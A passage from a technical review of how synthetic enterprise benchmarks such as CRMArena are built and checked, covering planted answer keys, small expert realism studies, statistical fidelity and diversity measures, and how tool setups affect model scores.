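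Questions that span several products state their own definitions and tie-breaking rules. If two customers still tie for first place where the question implies one winner, the team drops the question for that company. For each question about the company's internal databases, the code plants records that meet all the conditions and "near misses" that meet all but one. For example, a question might be how many jobs failed in one region and were not deleted. If almost every failed job meets the other two conditions, an agent that ignores them still gets the right number. To catch this, the team runs programs that deliberately drop a condition or read only one of two tables, and flags any question that one of them answers correctly.

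A program also checks the unanswerable questions about these databases. The language model that proposes a question must name the missing table or column needed to answer it, and the program rejects the question if the database already contains that information.

Gruenbaum and colleagues tested nine models on 33 questions, three times each, and sorted the results by type of failure. Of the 891 attempts, 561 were correct, 119 were wrong, 99 were false refusals, in which the model declined to answer a question that had an answer, and 112 gave no usable answer. Claude Opus 4.8 never gave a wrong answer. Its 23 failures were 10 false refusals and 13 attempts with no usable answer, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 17 wrong answers and 13 false refusals. The type of failure matters to a firm choosing a system, since a wrong figure in a sales report can do more damage than a blank.

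Even with exact answer keys, a small number of questions makes it hard to tell models apart. The nine models' accuracy ranged from 42.4% to 76.8%, but only three of the 36 pairwise differences were statistically significant. Exact keys also don't show why a question is hard. All nine models failed to find the median time to resolve a support ticket. The tool check confirms that an agent can reach the underlying facts, but not that it can gather enough of them within the test's limits of 25 turns, 40 tool calls and 8,000 characters per response.

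### Answers that no program can compute

For CRMArena's knowledge questions, Huang and colleagues gave a language model each help article and had it write questions with answers. The benchmark has about three questions for each of the company's 45 articles. No code computes these answers. If the model misread an article, or if another article gives a different rule, the answer key is wrong and the pipeline may not catch the error.

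The scoring is looser as well. Instead of comparing IDs, it uses an F1 score, which combines the share of the reply's words that appear in the key with the share of the key's words that appear in the reply:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the key is "30 days" and a system replies "You have 30 days to return the shoes", *R* is 1 but *P* is about a quarter, so F1 is about 0.4. The wrong reply "60 days" scores higher, at 0.5, because it shares one of its two words with the key. So an average of 50 on this task doesn't mean the system answered half the questions correctly.

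Experts can improve such answers. For *DOLOMITES*, a 2025 benchmark of professional writing, Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues recruited 266 people from 25 fields, each with formal education and at least three years' work in their field. Each participant described two writing tasks from their job, such as planning a lesson or drafting a legal petition, and gave each task's objective, procedure, input and output. Filtering left 519 tasks. Other experts from the same fields judged about 76% of them likely to be part of an expert's regular work.

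A language model then searched the web for documents that resembled each task and drafted up to ten examples from them. The expert who had described the task chose the most plausible of four drafts and corrected it, with the source passages and a model-written list of possible faults to refer to. This produced 1,857 examples. In a sample of 100, the experts had added facts to 88, changed facts in 65 and deleted facts from 20. The average example grew by about half. Most drafts had looked factually correct to the experts before editing, but many lacked depth.

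Using the drafts unedited would have put thin and sometimes wrong answers in the answer key. The expert who corrects a draft also wrote the task description, and so knows the task well. The drawback is that one person decides what a good answer looks like. Malaviya and colleagues provide a single reference answer for each example and acknowledge that other answers may be just as good. When two people compared pairs of model outputs for the same task, they agreed on the better one, or on a tie, in 75% of cases. The benchmark therefore relies mostly on language models as graders, whereas CRMArena can grade an answer by comparing two IDs.

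## Asking domain experts whether the data is realistic

A generated company may have a correct answer key and still look unrealistic to a support worker. Huang and colleagues had no real database to compare with CRMArena's shoe company, so they asked people who use Salesforce at work to spend an hour in the sandbox and rate its realism.

### An hour in the shoe company

Huang and colleagues recruited ten people through User Interviews, a platform that finds participants for research. Candidates needed a job title in customer service, technical support or account management, and had to use Salesforce "several times a day". Eight worked in customer service, one in technical support and one as an account executive. They were between 23 and 49 years old.

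Each participant logged in to the sandbox and followed a Google form. They spent five minutes exploring the records they would need, then had 45 minutes to answer five benchmark questions using the ordinary Salesforce screens. In the last ten minutes they rated the company as a whole, and then its main record types, on a five-point scale from "Very Unrealistic" to "Very Realistic". They gave reasons for their ratings and could answer "I don't know" for a record type.

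Seven participants rated the whole environment realistic, two very realistic and one unrealistic. Huang and colleagues report the nine positive ratings as 90% and conclude that the sandbox closely mirrors real systems.

Ten people are a small sample, though. Suppose a share *p* of all daily Salesforce users would give the company a positive rating (realistic or better), and the ten participants are a random draw from those users. The exact 95% interval excludes any *p* so low that nine or more positive ratings would occur less than 2.5% of the time. The lower limit therefore solves

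$$10p^9(1-p) + p^{10} = 0.025,$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.555. The upper limit solves 1 − *p*¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.997. The true share could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

That still rules out a company that most users would find fake. If only 30% of users would give a positive rating, nine or more of ten raters would do so in about one in 7,000 studies. But the study can't distinguish a company that convinces 60% of users from one that convinces 95%. The interval also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of raters. All ten rated the output of a single run of the pipeline, so their ratings are no evidence that a second run, or a run for a bank instead of a shoe company, would do as well.

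### Ratings for single record types

Huang and colleagues also report that "more than 77%" of the experts gave similarly high ratings to individual record types. With only ten experts, no single share can equal 77%, so this is probably an average. In the published chart, 62 of the 80 ratings across eight record types are positive, or 77.5%. The individual results appear to be as follows.

| Positive ratings out of ten | Record types | Exact 95% interval |
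|---|---|---|
| 10 | Support cases | 69–100% |
| 9 | Customers | 55–100% |
| 8 | Orders, emails, live chats | 44–97% |
| 7 | Products | 35–93% |
| 6 | Support staff, knowledge articles | 26–88% |

In the table, raters found GPT-4o's support cases more realistic than its help articles, but the differences between record types are no larger than chance would produce. Two randomly chosen raters agree on whether a randomly chosen record type is realistic 65.0% of the time. If every rater had a 77.5% chance of approving any type, two raters would agree 0.775² + 0.225² = 65.1% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, is therefore about zero. Real differences between the types may exist, but eight types and ten raters are too few to show them.

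The eight types also leave out price-list entries, the most numerous records in the shoe company.

### What the raters judged

The form defined each point on the scale. A "Realistic" company was one that "largely mirrored a real-world Salesforce setup, with minor inconsistencies". The five definitions for the whole environment refer to its structure, setup and configuration, but not to its data. Much of the setup was certain to look right because the sandbox is a real Salesforce account. A participant could therefore follow the definitions exactly and give a high rating to work that Salesforce's engineers had done.

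The written reasons suggest that some participants judged the Salesforce interface rather than the data. Huang and colleagues publish ten of these reasons as examples. The four favourable ones about the whole environment all concern how Salesforce looks or how easily the participant found things. One person compared the sandbox to "my usual Salesforce Dashboard", and another, who knew nothing about the company, had managed to "fumble my way around".

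The favourable reasons for record types are more informative about content. Three of the four are that the cases, emails or transcripts were lifelike, though one of these came with the caveat that the emails were not perfect. The fourth is that the fields were where a user would expect them. The one unfavourable reason is that the participant could not filter support staff by transfers and handle times, which is a complaint about the screens, not about anything GPT-4o wrote.

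The person who rated the whole company unrealistic said the customer pages had so little in them that the system did not feel "worked in". One of the participants who gave a favourable rating also noticed missing details on the contact and account pages. The schema explains both remarks, since it has only six fields for a contact, three of which are IDs, and seven for an account, while Salesforce's standard pages have room for many more. The format verifier could not catch the problem because every field in the schema was there. The complaint about sparse pages was the most useful comment in the study because a builder can fix the problem by generating more fields.

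The ratings also have no baseline, because no expert rated a real database under the same conditions. An expert who spent an hour in an unfamiliar firm's real Salesforce account might also find empty pages and odd emails. If nine in ten experts would call the real account realistic, the shoe company's ratings are as good as could be expected, but if nearly all would call it "Very Realistic", the shoe company's two ratings at that level are a poor result.

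An hour is also too short to notice faults that are spread over four years of records. Suppose the 3,234 emails were really 1,617 emails that GPT-4o had each written twice in slightly different words. A participant who opened 20 at random would have about a 6% chance of seeing both versions of the same email. They would also be unlikely to notice that complaints didn't rise after the holiday sales, or that all the support staff worked at the same speed. Finding such faults takes statistics on the whole database, such as the 28 automatic checks that Gruenbaum and colleagues run on their generated companies, or the comparison with real Czech bank data in *SynthCorp* (2026), a platform for building tests of data agents.

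### The CRMArena-Pro ratings

For CRMArena-Pro, Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of session with ten people for the business-to-business company and ten for the consumer company. This time they looked for people with job titles in sales and account management, and the tasks concerned sales and price quotes. None of the twenty participants listed a customer-service job. The data for both companies also includes support cases, live chats and help articles, which the benchmark asks questions about, but no one who handles such records as part of their job rated them.

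Huang and colleagues report that 66.7% of experts rated the business-to-business data as realistic or better, and 62.3% rated the consumer data that way. Ten people could not produce either figure, because each person would count for 10%. The first could be six of nine people if one did not answer. The second requires at least 53 people, 33 of whom would make up 62.3% after rounding.

The percentages most likely count ratings rather than people. The only scale in the appendix is for rating record types, and it includes an "I don't know" option. If ten people each rated eight types, as in the first study, they would produce 80 ratings. Leaving out three "I don't know" answers would give 77, and 48 positive ratings out of 77 is 62.3%. Huang and colleagues don't say how many types the participants rated or whether the calculation excluded "I don't know" answers, so this is only one calculation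 that fits. They may instead have averaged the percentages across types.

On either reading, the new ratings are best compared with the first study's 77.5% for record types, not its 90% for the whole environment. By that comparison, ratings fell by 11 points for one company and 15 for the other. The new data may be less convincing because it relies more on generated text and longer chains of records. But sales staff may also be stricter judges than support staff, or the two groups may have rated different record types. Huang and colleagues could have told these explanations apart by having both groups rate the same real database.

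The claims made for the data are stronger than these results support. Salesforce's page for businesses, *Evaluate LLM Agents for Enterprise Applications with CRMArena-Pro*, describes the data as "rigorously validated by CRM experts" and "truly representative of a live enterprise system", though more than a third of the ratings for the consumer company were neutral or worse. In the 2026 version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Huang and colleagues call the nineteen tasks "expert-validated". This can apply to the choice of tasks, but hardly to the questions, since ten people with five questions each can have seen at most 50 of the 2,140 questions for each company.

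### What closer reading found in another study

Mattukat, Braun and Lichter (2026), in *Can ChatGPT Generate Realistic Synthetic System Requirement Specifications?*, ran a larger expert study on another kind of generated document. A system requirement specification describes what planned software must do, for whom and within what limits. Companies rarely publish theirs, so researchers face the same shortage as they do with customer records. In January 2025 the team had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, write specifications for ten industries, and improved the prompts over ten rounds. The final documents follow a fixed template and average 716 words.

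GPT-4o also graded the realism of its own documents from 0 to 1, and gave them 0.90 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same documents an average of 0.64, and when it graded one healthcare document ten times, its scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.73. Mattukat and colleagues concluded that such scores are too unreliable to replace expert review, although the models' written comments helped them find unrealistic passages.

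Mattukat and colleagues advertised a questionnaire through personal contacts, LinkedIn and the mailing list of a German software-engineering group. The 83 participants were unpaid, and about 61% had at least seven years' experience. Each saw a document from an industry they said they knew, judged each of its four parts as realistic or unrealistic, with room for comments, and then rated the whole document on a five-point scale. Participants reported their own expertise, and the researchers could not check it.

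The experts returned 87 questionnaires, 70 of them complete. Overall, 61.4% called the document somewhat or very realistic and 14.3% called it artificial, which is consistent with 43 and 10 of the 70. The study had seven times as many raters as CRMArena, but the 95% confidence interval for the share who called the document realistic is still wide, from about 49% to 73%.

The participants also left 227 comments. The complaints about parts they had marked unrealistic fell into four groups:

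- generic wording, which one participant called "buzzword bingo";
- too little detail to be usable;
- requirements that did not fit together, such as EU standards for a system outside the EU;
- implausible ambitions, such as 15,000 users in the first round.

Participants who seemed, from their comments and the time they took, to have examined a document in depth found major faults that were visible only on close inspection. Many of these faults concerned budgets, the description of the users, and targets for speed and reliability. Several were contradictions between a later part of a document and an earlier one.

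Mattukat and colleagues print an example specification, for a freight company's software, that shows why readers miss such problems. In the first part, the system has about 20,000 active users across 30 countries. In the third part, it must handle 10,000 users at once. Each number looks normal on its own, and a company might have a reason for both, but only a reader who remembers the first will ask why half of all users would be logged in at the same time.

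Mattukat and colleagues offer three explanations for the favourable ratings. Language models write in a confident, orderly style that makes weak content look sound. The documents are complex, so finding contradictions takes effort. The participants also knew an AI had written the text, which could have made some generous and others suspicious. The study can't separate these causes because it had no human-written specifications for comparison. The researchers also didn't assign some people to read closely and others to skim, so the participants who took longer may have been more critical to begin with.

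The result is still relevant to the Salesforce studies. If many experts overlook contradictions in a 700-word document, they are likely to overlook more in thousands of linked emails, orders and cases while also answering five questions in 45 minutes. A support agent who reads one polite, well-formed complaint has no reason to check it against the order it refers to.

### A stronger expert study

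A better study needs a control database, ideally of real data, that experts rate in the same way. A firm's own support staff see its customer records every day and could rate them at work, so that only the ratings leave the company. To stop staff from recognising their own customers, the researchers could take the records from another region and replace the names in both databases. If no firm agrees, support workers could write a few hundred cases by hand. The control might score lower than GPT-4o's version, since people in a hurry write worse emails than a language model does, and that would show how much polish raises the ratings.

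A useful third database would be a copy of the shoe company's with the emails shuffled between cases, so that a customer with torn laces receives an apology for a late parcel. If experts rate this copy as highly as the original, their ratings don't depend on the content of the records.

The raters should not know which database they are looking at, so both have to appear in the same software with the same fields showing. Otherwise, raters will recognize the synthetic database by its empty fields. Researchers can count the difference in field coverage and report it separately. They can also ask the blind raters to guess whether each record is real. If the raters are right about half the time, they can't tell real records from synthetic ones.

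Ten raters are too few to compare the realism of a real and a synthetic database. If 95% of users would call the real database realistic and 80% would say the same of the synthetic one, a study needs about 75 raters per database to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs fewer if each person rates both, because a strict rater is then strict with both.

Questions about content should be kept separate from questions about the interface. "Could a customer of yours have sent this email?" and "Would a colleague have handled the case this way?" are about what the generator wrote. "Was it easy to find your way round?" is about Salesforce, so the answers should not count towards realism. Asking about individual records also lets several raters judge the same items, so their agreement can be measured properly. If agreement is low, the question may be vague, or normal practice may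 differ between the raters' firms. In either case, an average rating would be hard to interpret.

Experts should also spend part of the session looking for errors. A participant could receive the complete history of one customer, from the first order to the last email, and list everything that doesn't fit. To estimate how many errors the participants miss, the researchers can plant some of their own, such as a quote with a different discount from the one agreed on the phone. If the experts find *s* of *S* planted errors and *n* genuine ones, the estimated total number of genuine errors is

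$$\hat{N} = \frac{nS}{s}.$$

If the experts find 8 of 20 planted errors (40%) and 12 genuine ones, the estimated total is 30 genuine errors, 18 of which are still in the data. The true number is higher if the planted errors are easier to spot than GPT-4o's own, so the researchers should model the planted errors on the kinds of mistake already found.

This need not take more expert time than Huang and colleagues' first study, which used ten hours in total. The average customer in the shoe company has about five support cases and 16 emails, which an experienced support agent could read in perhaps 20 minutes. At that rate, ten experts could check the histories of 30 customers in the same ten hours of combined work.

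## Comparing synthetic data with real data

An expert can look at a few dozen records in an hour, but a program can count all of them. Some useful checks require only the record counts and a rough idea of how a firm works, without a real dataset.

### What CRMArena's record counts imply

CRMArena's counts of support cases, support staff, customers and orders are each plausible for the mid-sized firm that Huang and colleagues had in mind, but the ratios between them are not. The 977 support cases come to about ten for each support agent, or one every five months. One person closing five cases a day would get through them all in about nine months. The company has one support agent for every two of its 196 customer contacts, and 47 support cases for every 100 orders.

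A real support desk's records would be denser and more uneven. In the reference model that Gruenbaum and colleagues use for the companies they build with code, a few customers account for much of the support activity. About 78% of events happen in local business hours and 6% at weekends, and activity rises near the end of each quarter. Their companies also have records belonging to staff who have left.

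The small number of cases matters most for tasks that compare groups of them. CRMArena has 130 questions about whether a product received far more cases in one month than in others, and none of them is deliberately unanswerable. The average product has about two cases in four years. If the cases fell at random across 500 products and 48 months, only about 20 pairs of cases would share both a product and a month. So either GPT-4o concentrated the complaints on certain products, or many questions concern the same few products, or a month with a single case can count as a peak. Counting the cases per product in the published records would settle this.

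The questions about which state closes cases fastest have a similar problem. An average quarter has 61 cases. If customers were spread evenly over the 50 states, each state would have about one case, and the fastest state would often be one with a single quick case. The question would still have a correct answer, but the agent often wouldn't need to average anything to find it.

The price data has a different flaw, since every product appears in all 44 price books. A real firm would probably have that many because they list different products. For example, a wholesale list might leave out some shoes, and a 2021 list would lack products launched in 2023. The flaw does little harm in CRMArena because none of its 14 question templates concerns prices, but it would matter in a test of price quotes, where an agent may need to notice that a product isn't on a customer's list.

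### Fields, links and variety

A builder who has a sample of real data can compare the synthetic data with it directly. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) divides the measures for generated tables into validity, fidelity and diversity. Validity measures whether each row follows the schema's rules. Fidelity measures how closely the synthetic distribution matches the real one, for single fields, pairs of fields and whole records. Diversity measures how much of the real distribution the synthetic data covers.

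For a field with categories, a common fidelity measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the real shares *p* and the synthetic shares *q*:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

Suppose a real support desk marks 30% of its cases low priority, 50% normal, 12% high and 8% urgent, while the generator gives each level 25%. The total variation distance is ½(5 + 25 + 13 + 17) = 30 points, so 30% of the synthetic cases would need a different priority to match the real ones. For numerical values, the Wasserstein distance measures how far the synthetic values would have to move on average to match the real ones. If every synthetic case closed ten hours sooner than its real counterpart, the distance would be ten hours.

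Blank fields need the same comparison, because real records have many blanks and a generator may produce too few or put them in the wrong places. Links between fields need a separate check, because a generator could get the mix of products and the mix of complaints right but pair them wrongly, such as by matching a yoga mat with a complaint about pinched toes. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark built from public credit-default datasets, compares the correlations between fields in the real data with those in the synthetic data.

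One measure of diversity is the Vendi score. It starts from a table of how similar each sample is to every other, divides the table by the number of samples *m*, and combines the eigenvalues λ of the result:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is roughly the number of completely different samples that would be as diverse as the set. If 100 customer emails consist of 50 emails in two wordings each, and the similarity measure treats the two wordings as identical, the score is at most 50.

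### Training a classifier to tell real from synthetic

Synthetic records can look wrong as a whole even when every field and pair of fields matches the real data. A classifier two-sample test checks for this. As *TabSCM* (2026) describes it, the researcher labels each row as real or synthetic, splits the rows at random, trains a classifier on one part and scores it on the other. They then repeat this with new splits and average the results.

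The usual score is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) defines it as a probability:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\big(h(x^+) > h(x^-)\big).$$

Here *h* is the classifier's estimate of how likely a record is to be real, *x*⁺ is a random real record and *x*⁻ is a random synthetic one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier separates real from synthetic records no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks every real record above every synthetic one.

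Suppose the classifier gives three real emails scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three synthetic emails 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The first real email scores higher than all three synthetic ones, and the other two real emails each score higher than two. The real email therefore scores higher in seven of the nine real-synthetic pairs. This gives an AUC of 7/9, or 0.78, so the classifier can often spot the synthetic emails.

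*PaMIR* treats an AUC below 0.5 as a sign that the generator copied real rows. If a copy labelled "synthetic" is in the training set and the real original is in the test set, the classifier learns to call that record synthetic and misclassifies the original. *PaMIR* therefore ranks generators by how close their AUC is to 0.5, whether above or below.

The result of the test depends on the classifier. Gruenbaum and colleagues cite work showing that a simple linear classifier can barely distinguish a table from a copy in which every column has been shuffled separately, although the shuffling destroys every link between fields. A classifier made of many small decision trees does detect the difference. The test can also exaggerate the difference between real and synthetic data because of a single field. If every synthetic customer had an address ending in "example.com", the AUC would be 1 however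 lifelike the rest was, so a builder should check which fields the classifier relies on.

A language model can also serve as the classifier, but the results depend on which model is used. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026) tested several models on labeling samples from tables as real or synthetic. On census data, Llama called most samples synthetic regardless of how realistic the generator's output was, while Gemini did so less often for two of the three generators once it also received statistics about the table.

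### Damaging data on purpose

*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) damaged good data in controlled ways to test whether such measures detect known faults. The data were recorded tasks for AI agents, with the user's instructions, the correct calls to software tools and the final answer. Three public benchmarks, none drawn from a working firm's logs, stood in for real data: 225 conversations about tourist attractions, 200 sets of requests on subjects such as file operations and travel booking, and 260 planning questions.

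*SynAE* reports validity, fidelity and diversity separately. Validity here means that the tool calls or the answer accomplish what the user asked for, which is closer to item validity than to matching a schema. By default, a small language model, Mistral 7B, judges this. On 100 synthetic conversations, its agreement with human labels beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.61.

One fidelity measure isn't enough, because synthetic data can have high precision and low recall. *Precision* is the share of synthetic samples that lie close to a real one, and *recall* is the share of real samples that have a synthetic one nearby. Wang and colleagues made a dataset that repeated a single attraction conversation 225 times and had a model generate new answers to it. The answers had a precision of 0.992 and a recall of 0.004, so nearly every answer looked like real data, but together they covered almost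 none of it. An expert who reads a few records and judges whether each one looks real is in effect checking precision but not recall.

Measures of diversity can also disagree. Wang and colleagues blanked out a share of the words in the attraction conversations and had a model fill the gaps, and they report that this method makes the data more diverse. With 90% of the words blanked, the Vendi score for the instructions rose from 9.8 to 25.0. But a second measure, which tracks how evenly the conversations cover combinations of city and attraction type, fell from 4.26 to 2.55. The wording became more varied while the subject matter narrowed, and the narrowing may matter more for a test of an attraction guide.

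Wang and colleagues also show how a builder might use the scores to repair a dataset. They took half of the attraction types and removed 90% of the conversations about them, then tried two ways of filling the gap. Replacing keywords, such as "art" with "sporting", raised diversity from 0.48 to 0.65 but cut validity from 1.0 to 0.82, because an instruction might now request sporting attractions while the next line still offered museums or concerts. Generating new conversations with GPT-4o mini gave a validity of 0.99, a fidelity of 0.94 and a diversity of 0.70, close to the original data's diversity of 0.72. The unbalanced dataset had a perfect fidelity score, so fidelity must have been measured against that dataset. A generator can therefore raise its fidelity score by reproducing the gaps in its sample as well as the strengths.

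### Three rounds of course reviews

Another 2026 study, *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026), compared real and synthetic data as part of the generation process. GPT-5 nano wrote 10,000 student reviews of courses. Each review had labels for one to three topics, such as workload or exam fairness, and for whether the student felt positive, neutral or negative about each.

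Before producing the full set, they ran three rounds of testing. In each round, a judge model read 30 real reviews of online computer-science courses and 30 synthetic ones, and labelled each as real or synthetic, giving reasons. When the judge correctly identified synthetic reviews, an editing step used its reasons to rewrite the generator's instructions. The reasons included overly polished prose and an overly neat balance of praise and criticism.

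| Round | Correct verdicts out of 60 | Synthetic reviews spotted out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 5 |
| 2 | 26 | 1 |
| 3 | 26 | 0 |

In the third round the judge called all 30 synthetic reviews real, along with 26 of the 30 real ones (last column). A judge that answers "real" to nearly everything will score about 50% whatever it reads, so an accuracy near 50% doesn't by itself show that the synthetic reviews are realistic. Aperstein and Apartsin don't claim that the synthetic reviews are indistinguishable from real ones. They require the 95% interval for accuracy to stay within ten points of chance, and the third round's interval runs from 32% to 56%.

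In a later test that supports their caution, GPT-5.4 flagged 97.5% of whole synthetic reviews as synthetic, compared with 15% of real ones. This is hard to reconcile with the third round, though the judge's settings or the reviews sampled may explain the difference. When it read one sentence at a time, it flagged only 37% of synthetic sentences, compared with 16% of real ones.

Weak signals from individual sentences add up over a whole review. A typical synthetic review has about ten sentences. If the model flagged each sentence independently at those rates, 78% of synthetic reviews would have three or more flagged sentences, against 21% of real ones. The model distinguished whole reviews even better than this, so it probably also used the way the sentences fit together. Aperstein and Apartsin tested whether covering many topics made a review look synthetic by joining real sentences from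 different reviews of the same course. The model flagged only 19% of these combined reviews.

For a customer database, this means that testing emails one at a time may miss what a whole case history would reveal.

The sentiments within each synthetic review also matched too rarely. In three sets of real feedback, between 50% and 72% of the reviews that covered several topics had the same sentiment about all of them, because students who like a course tend to like most things about it. Only 22% of the synthetic ones did, because the program that chose the labels picked each sentiment independently. With three equally likely sentiments, two topics match a third of the time and three topics a ninth of the time, which predicts about 24% for this dataset. Aperstein and Apartsin raised the share to 51% by first choosing an overall attitude for each student, much as CRMArena gives its customers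 a hidden shopping habit.

### Making clinical data more realistic

A comparison with real data can also contradict the builders' idea of realism. Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints*, worked on an Oracle benchmark about care gaps (tests or treatments that a patient is due). The patients came from Synthea, which simulates medical histories, and staff playing clinicians entered scenarios for them in a demonstration health-record system.

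Each row of the benchmark pairs a patient with a measure, such as yearly blood-sugar monitoring. Only 12.75% of rows were "actionable", meaning the data established whether the patient had met the measure. All the measure descriptions started with one of three words. The benchmark nevertheless passed the team's existing checks of its usefulness for AI agents.

Bazgir and colleagues therefore treated usefulness as a limit and realism as the goal. In their notation, a revised dataset *D′* should maximise the weighted improvement in the realism measures *r*, subject to a floor on every usefulness measure *u*:

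$$\max_{D'} \sum_k w_k\,\Delta r_k(D', D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_j(D') \ge \max\{\tau_j,\; u_j(D)-\epsilon_j\} \text{ for all } j.$$

Here τ is the absolute floor, 0.90, and ε is the largest drop they would accept. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they wrote fixed rules that filled in some missing outcomes, dates and supporting facts, and reworded the descriptions. A second revision changed 16 descriptions again to recover recommendations lost in the first. For comparison, they made a "dense control" that filled in far more data but left the descriptions alone. They also had summary figures, but no individual records, for a reference group from actual operations.

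| Dataset | Patient-measure pairs without evidence | Actionable rows | Patients with no actionable row | Descriptions starting with the three commonest first words | Lowest usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.4% | 12.8% | 38.9% | 100% | 0.925 |
| First revision | 72.2% | 20.1% | 3.1% | 55.6% | 0.950 |
| Second revision | 72.2% | 20.1% | 3.1% | 55.6% | 0.975 |
| Dense control | 59.4% | 33.4% | 0.04% | 100% | 0.917 |
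| Reference group | 67.0% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 100% | not comparable |

The revisions moved the first two figures towards the reference group and the next two away from it. About 30% of the reference patients have no actionable row, but the revisions cut the share of such patients in the synthetic data to 3%. The reference descriptions all start with the same few words, so the repetitive wording that Bazgir and colleagues set out to remove is normal in the real system. On their own measure of distance from the reference group, the original scored 9.70 and both revisions scored 30.69. Across the four data columns in the table, the average gap from the reference group is 9.5 points for the original, 21.7 for the revisions and 10.4 for the dense control, which Bazgir and colleagues designed to be unrealistic.

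Bazgir and colleagues conclude that internal realism and closeness to a source are separate goals. This has some merit, since one reference group may not be typical and a benchmark may need more usable rows than real data has. But a simpler explanation for the last two columns is that the team guessed wrong about what real records look like.

The floor also covered only one of the benchmark's two task types. In the other, where a system explains a patient's care gap, the share of outputs with date errors or harmful inventions rose from 6 of 23 to 10 of 22 after the second revision. These samples are small, and the increase could mean either harder data or worse data.

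The benchmark's personal details were also too complete, with far fewer gaps than the reference group's. In the reference group, race was unknown in 65% of records, language in 64% and gender in 12%, and age was unreadable in 12%. None of the revision rules addressed missing details. Many preventive tests are only for certain ages, so an agent tested on complete records may never have had to handle a patient whose age is missing.

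### What a good match leaves out

A benchmark could have unrepresentative questions even if no classifier could tell its synthetic database from a real company's. For a shoe company, the tasks might be about which support agent transferred the most cases, while staff mostly want to know whether a refund has gone out. To check this, a builder needs to compare the test questions with a log of real requests. The log would also show how often people ask about things that never happened. In five of CRMArena's tasks, 30% of the questions are of this kind.

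Realistic reviews can also have labels that don't match their text. Aperstein and Apartsin used GPT-5.2 to check 250 of the synthetic course reviews against their labels under strict instructions. It found 77% of the labelled topics in the text, but the sentiment matched the label for only 42%.

### Checks without a real sample

Real data is often unavailable because privacy law or a customer contract forbids its use, or because the benchmark's builder works outside the firm that holds the data. Gruenbaum and colleagues use three substitutes: the plan from which their program generated the data, altered copies of the data, and reference statistics.

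The simplest check compares the generated data with its plan. For each column in the generated databases, the plan gives the allowed values, the expected share of blanks and the links to other columns, and a program tests the finished rows against it. This catches generation errors but doesn't show whether the plan is realistic.

The altered copies test whether the data contains links at all. The program shuffles each column separately, which keeps every value but breaks the links, and a classifier then tries to tell the original from the shuffled copy. A high AUC is the desired result in this test. The same test would suit CRMArena's cases. If a classifier couldn't distinguish them from a shuffled copy, then either the hidden differences in staff skill had no effect on the cases or ten cases per person are too few to reveal it. Passing would only show that links exist, not that they are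 realistic, so data in which the most careless support agents transferred the fewest cases would also pass.

Gruenbaum and colleagues also measure how strongly the columns are linked. They estimate how many rows match a query by assuming that the columns are unrelated and their values evenly spread, then compare the estimate with the actual count. If 10% of 1,000 cases concern boots and 10% concern leaks, the estimate is about 10 cases of leaking boots. If there are really 60, the *q-error*, the larger count divided by the smaller, is 6. A q-error close to 1 across many queries suggests that the data has little structure.

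The scorecard uses the reference statistics in 28 checks on single fields, links, timing, the spread of activity across customers, and text. For 23 generated companies, the average score rose from 60.3 to 99.1 when the team switched on its realism features. However, the scorecard skips any check that has too little data. All 23 companies had enough data for the timing and text checks, but only four had enough for the spread across customers, and at most seven had enough for each of the other two groups. Between 7 and 16 of the companies were therefore scored on timing and text alone. Skipping checks is still better than scoring noise, since in one company with 12 customers the same correlation was 0.55 with one random seed and −0.26 with another.

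The team's separate detector of machine-made patterns also flags data in which every parent record has the same number of linked records. This was the most common fault in the older version of their program, accounting for 40 of the 137 found. CRMArena's price list has the same pattern, with exactly 44 entries for every product.

A firm that can't release its records may still be able to release summary figures, as in the clinical study. For a support desk, useful figures would include the number of cases per agent per month, the share of cases from the 10% of customers with the most cases, the share of blank entries in each field and the share of requests with no answer. None of these figures identifies a customer if the groups are large enough, and the first would have shown that CRMArena has too few cases for its staff.

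## Measuring how hard the test is

However realistic the data, measuring a test's difficulty means running systems on it, and the results depend on more than the data.

### Large databases and hard questions

Huang and colleagues call CRMArena the most complex benchmark in a comparison with three others. Their figures describe the schema:

| Benchmark | Record types | Links per type | Total links (worked out) |
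|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tau-Bench | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 7 | 0.86 | 6 |
| CRMArena | 16 | 1.31 | 21 |

These figures measure structural complexity, but extra record types affect an agent only if a question involves them. An agent doesn't need the price list to answer a question about handle times, for example.

More links can even make a test easier. Huang and colleagues linked each case to a product and a labelled issue as a simplification. Without those links, the questions about common complaints would be much harder, but the complexity figure would fall from 1.31 to about 1.19.

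The tools also affect the scores. The overall scores below come from the same questions and database, and only the setup differs. Function calling gives the model 27 functions that the researchers wrote.

| Model | Act | ReAct | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | not tested | 57.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.2% | 33.8% | 51.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.4% | 34.3% | 41.8% |
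| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 35.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.7% | 28.3% | 19.5% |

Compared with ReAct, hand-made functions raise GPT-4o's score by 16 points and its cost per question from $0.18 to $0.31. They lower GPT-4o mini's score by nine points, and DeepSeek-R1 falls below the 16.7% that always replying "None" would get. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads in the Act setup but comes fourth with functions.

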